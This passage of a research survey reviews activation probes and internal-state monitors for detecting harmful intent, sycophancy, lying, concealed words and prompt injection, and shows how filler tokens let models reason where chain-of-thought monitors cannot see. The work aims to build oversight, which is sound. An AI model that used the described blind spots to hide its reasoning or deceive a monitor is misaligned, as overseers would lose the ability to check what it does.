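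The window rule is a good compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. Even with equal weights, a token that scores 5 among nine zeros gives its window an average of 0.5, which is 50 times the earlier 0.01. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

No rule was best on every test. The window rule missed 26.25% of conversations in which the harmful aim emerged over several turns, probably because no ten-token stretch contained enough evidence. The mean missed 63.32% of these conversations.

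### Evidence in one word or in the whole conversation

Averaging can work well on ordinary conversations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on other datasets, most of them natural conversations and documents. Attention pooling, the mean and a mean weighted by the tokens' own scores did best. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. Taking the maximum nearly matched the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, which may be because a few specific words decided the label.

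McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on nearly all its tokens. They recommend probes as a first filter because their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language model monitor caught 55%.

Bajwa and Poesio found the same order for detecting high-stakes conversations but the opposite order for detecting sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, the best mean-pooled probe reached 0.774, attention pooling 0.755 and the best last-token probe 0.687. For sycophancy, a last-token probe scored highest, at 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes scored lowest.

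The sycophancy result probably comes from how the examples were built. A typical reply was "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and only the country differed between a sycophantic reply and an honest one. Mean pooling diluted that one word with the words both replies shared. Real sycophancy can run through several paragraphs, so this result is weak evidence for last-token pooling in general.

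The best pooling rule can differ even between related tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used probes to measure environmental, social and governance content. Last-token pooling worked best for environmental content, while taking the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

A probe should also be trained on the positions it will read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probe directions at the last token and then scored every token with them. Taking the maximum of these scores was worse than using the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. According to the paper, states at other positions have different averages and spreads, so a probe fitted to all positions might have done better. For the same reason, a probe trained on words may do badly on turn-boundary tokens even if they contain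 the evidence.

### Requiring more than one suspicious token

A few technical terms can cause a false alarm in a harmless conversation between experts. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to prevent this in a monitor that runs while the model writes. They averaged the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens at each position, then took the mean of the eight highest averages:

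$$z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar z_t, \qquad \bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}$$

During training, a penalty also discouraged isolated spikes in harmless conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method improved detection of dangerous biology conversations by 35.55% relative to strong existing methods. The improvement was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology conversations.

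The formula does not strictly require several pieces of evidence. The windows move one token at a time, so a single token appears in 16 of them, and all eight of the highest averages can come from the same spike. Most of the protection may therefore come from the averaging and the training penalty. Requiring non-overlapping windows would be a stricter test.

### Reading an inserted assistant header

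A monitor can also add a token for the probe to read. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) paused a model partway through a reply, inserted the assistant header into a copy of the conversation, and read the model's state at that header. The original reply could then continue without the extra header.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's states at the inserted header with its states at the last token it had written, using harmful and harmless conversations. The two kinds of conversation were hard to separate right after the user's prompt. As the reply got longer, they became easier to separate at the header and harder to separate at the last written token. This trend appeared on two-dimensional maps of the states, which can distort distances. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the full states, sampled every 25 tokens up to 500. The header classifiers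 were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations in several model families, and were clearly more accurate than classifiers trained on the last written token.

The extra evidence in a longer reply can't explain the difference, because both positions can attend to the same text. A more likely reason is that the state at an ordinary word increasingly represents the next word, as Lys and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, while the state at the header has to prepare a whole new reply.

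The type of token also mattered. Tokens from the assistant header separated the conversations much better than an inserted newline did, and the role word "assistant" often worked best. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, because models learn to refuse harmful requests directly after this header. This could also explain why last-token pooling did so badly for McKenzie and colleagues. Refusal training encourages a model to collect evidence of harm at the header, but nothing comparable encourages it to collect evidence about a conversation's stakes there. Operators should therefore test the header separately for each property the monitor has to detect.

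More generally, a model's safety decisions can depend heavily on template tokens, so operators should test a monitor with the exact template they deploy.

### What else turn boundaries hold

Turn boundaries also hold information about the character a model is playing. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B in three settings: as the default assistant, as one of four characters, such as a dog or an English teacher, and as the author of a story. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features at the five template tokens between the user's turn and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". They then discarded features that were rarely active, did not distinguish the settings, or depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

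| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Of these, at the final newline | 18 | 83 | 90 |

The final newline accounts for 65 of the 117 features gained between layers 9 and 17, and for 72 of the 88 gained between layers 9 and 22. Most of the new features concerned tone, or concepts such as animals and teaching. The model predicts the first word of its reply from this newline, so it makes sense that information about who is speaking builds up there. A probe reading the newline at layer 9 would miss most of that information.

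However, the study read no content words except "you" and "I", so it can't show that boundaries hold more than the rest of the text. Danilov and colleagues also added or subtracted the features at every position, which showed that a feature could change the model's style, but not that the model used the copy at the newline. Patching only the newline would test whether it did.

### Which states to translate into words

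Some monitors produce a description instead of a score. A natural language autoencoder has one model trained to describe an internal state in a short paragraph and another trained to reconstruct the state from that paragraph. Each description takes about 130 generated tokens, so describing every position of a long conversation is impractical.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests which scores can pick out in advance the positions worth describing. The researchers described every position, generating 4.7 million descriptions across 14 combinations of model and dataset. A judge model then decided whether each description was about the threat in question, such as a lie, a concealed word or an instruction hidden in a document.

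A ranking based only on chat structure (who was speaking, whether the token belonged to the template, and where it stood in the conversation) usually worked best. In 12 of the 14 combinations, it ranked positions better than the best single measure of the model's computation, such as attention or the size of the state. The table shows how often describing 5% of positions produced at least one description about the threat, as a percentage of how often describing all positions did.

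| Dataset | Chosen by chat structure | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (OpenPromptInjection) | 99.5 | 76.1 |
| Concealed words | 95.8 | 59.4 |
| Attempts to override instructions (Tensor Trust) | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On Tensor Trust, 68% to 86% of all positions gave a relevant description, so the choice of position mattered little. On Liars' Bench, a set of honest and lying conversations, choosing tokens by chat structure reached only 81.3%, because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation.

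Template tokens between the last message and the reply were not always the best choice either. The best combination of two computed measures ranked them above the input for both instruction datasets in every model, but well below the input for Liars' Bench in both models tested.

A monitor that reads only a few tokens can waste some of those reads on attention sinks. Relevant descriptions were rare in ten combinations. In seven of these, the token ranked first by the best single measure never produced a relevant description. In five of those seven, that token had a massive activation, and the state of such a token contains almost no information about the text. Combining two measures often avoided this. An operator who ranks positions by the size or concentration of their states should first exclude tokens with massive activations.

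Choosing tokens by chat structure may not work as well on other conversations, because the ranking was learned from labelled descriptions in the same dataset, and each dataset put the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. A description can also be relevant when nothing went wrong. On Tensor Trust, the model was told to protect an access code, and descriptions of it obeying that instruction counted as relevant.

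### What attention to BOS says about a citation

Attention weights are convenient for a monitor because they require no descriptions and often no access to the states. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts whether an answer is right from the entropy of each head's attention, which is low when the head concentrates on a few tokens. Averaging the entropy over tokens beat taking the maximum by at most about 0.02 AUROC, and taking the minimum worked worst. However, entropy can't distinguish an idle head that puts all its attention on BOS from a head that puts it all on the decisive word, because it is close to zero for both.

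Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, measured attention to BOS directly. They asked Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to write reports from up to 15 documents and cite a document for each claim. A citation counted as false if the document did not support the claim. The BOS score for head $h$ in layer $l$ is the attention that the citation number, at position $i$, gives to the first token:

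$$\text{BAS}^{(l,h)} = a^{(l,h)}_{i,1}$$

FACTUM combines this with three other scores, which measure how well the citation matches the documents it attends to, how much the MLP adds to the state, and whether the MLP and attention outputs point in the same direction. In both models, correct citations had higher BOS scores than false ones. Dassen and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses BOS to combine information from the documents.

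That interpretation is doubtful, because BOS comes before the documents and its state can't contain information from them. High attention to BOS could instead mean that the model had already selected a source, so many heads had no more information to retrieve. For a false citation, more heads might still be attending to the documents. The score could also reflect position. If false citations become more common late in a report, anything that changes attention to BOS as the text grows would produce the same correlation.

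Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing correct and false citations at similar positions. They could also keep the attention weights fixed and set the value vector of BOS to zero. If the citations stayed the same, BOS attention would reflect the model's certainty rather than cause correct citations.

A symptom can still be useful to a monitor, but FACTUM is not yet accurate enough to act on alone. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.737 on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.67 for two simple measures of the model's uncertainty. It caught 69% of false citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were false. The dataset for this model was small, with 465 correct and 107 false citations. The improvement came from adding the BOS and direction-matching scores together, so it does not show how much BOS contributed.

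### What text monitors cannot see

The concealed-word tests by Torrielli and colleagues show how much text can leave out. They used models fine-tuned with other researchers' methods to hint at a secret word without saying it. Each model had three copies, each with a different secret word. For the same prompt, descriptions of a copy's states named its own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A monitor that reads only the prompt could not tell the copies apart.

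Filler tokens (dots, counting numbers or other fixed text between a question and its answer) are an extreme case. The filler is the same for every question, so a text monitor can't learn from it how the model is working out the answer. The monitor can check only the question and the final answer.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. Small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with special training. Pfau and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently, and later ones did. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on mathematics problems from 45% to 51% when it could not reason in writing.

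Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler for five of them.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
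| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, so its result is weak evidence about whether it can use filler. Counting did not help Qwen3-235B, but other filler, such as lists of animals, did on some tasks.

### Reading the filler from inside

A model's internal states can reveal some of the missing steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Filler tokens raised DeepSeek's accuracy on such questions only from 21% to 24%, but raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

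Much of the evidence travelled through the filler. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question. With 100 dots, that share fell to 3% or 4% at the same layer, while 18% went to the dots, which themselves attended to the question. For the tungsten question, the first number (74) was typically readable at early dots, the second (6) at later ones, and the sum (80) in late layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

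Brauer and colleagues then copied the keys and values at the filler positions from one question into a second. When the questions required recalling one fact and adding a number, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler therefore held information that the model used.

Only some of the dots carried the information. In questions with two facts and 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the full effect. A monitor that read one arbitrary dot would probably have missed the information.

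To read the hidden values without knowing them in advance, Brauer and colleagues converted the state at each filler position into scores for vocabulary words, then subtracted the average over many questions to remove words that scored highly regardless of the question. They added up the remaining scores over positions and layers and gave the 50 highest-scoring words to another language model, which identified the hidden values in 82% to 94% of cases. This model relied heavily on contextual words, such as the names of elements. When the non-numerical words were removed, its accuracy on questions with two facts fell from 82.3% to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

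These tests used only questions the model answered correctly, and the hidden values could each be expressed as a single number or name. A plan or an intention may be much harder to read this way, and the method can't detect information that doesn't appear as vocabulary words. It also requires access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

Filler tokens can also help a model without carrying any evidence. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, and multiplication accuracy still improved. Because the filler positions had no access to the question, the benefit must have come from something else, such as a change in positions or in how attention was distributed. In such a case, a probe at the filler positions would find no information about the question.
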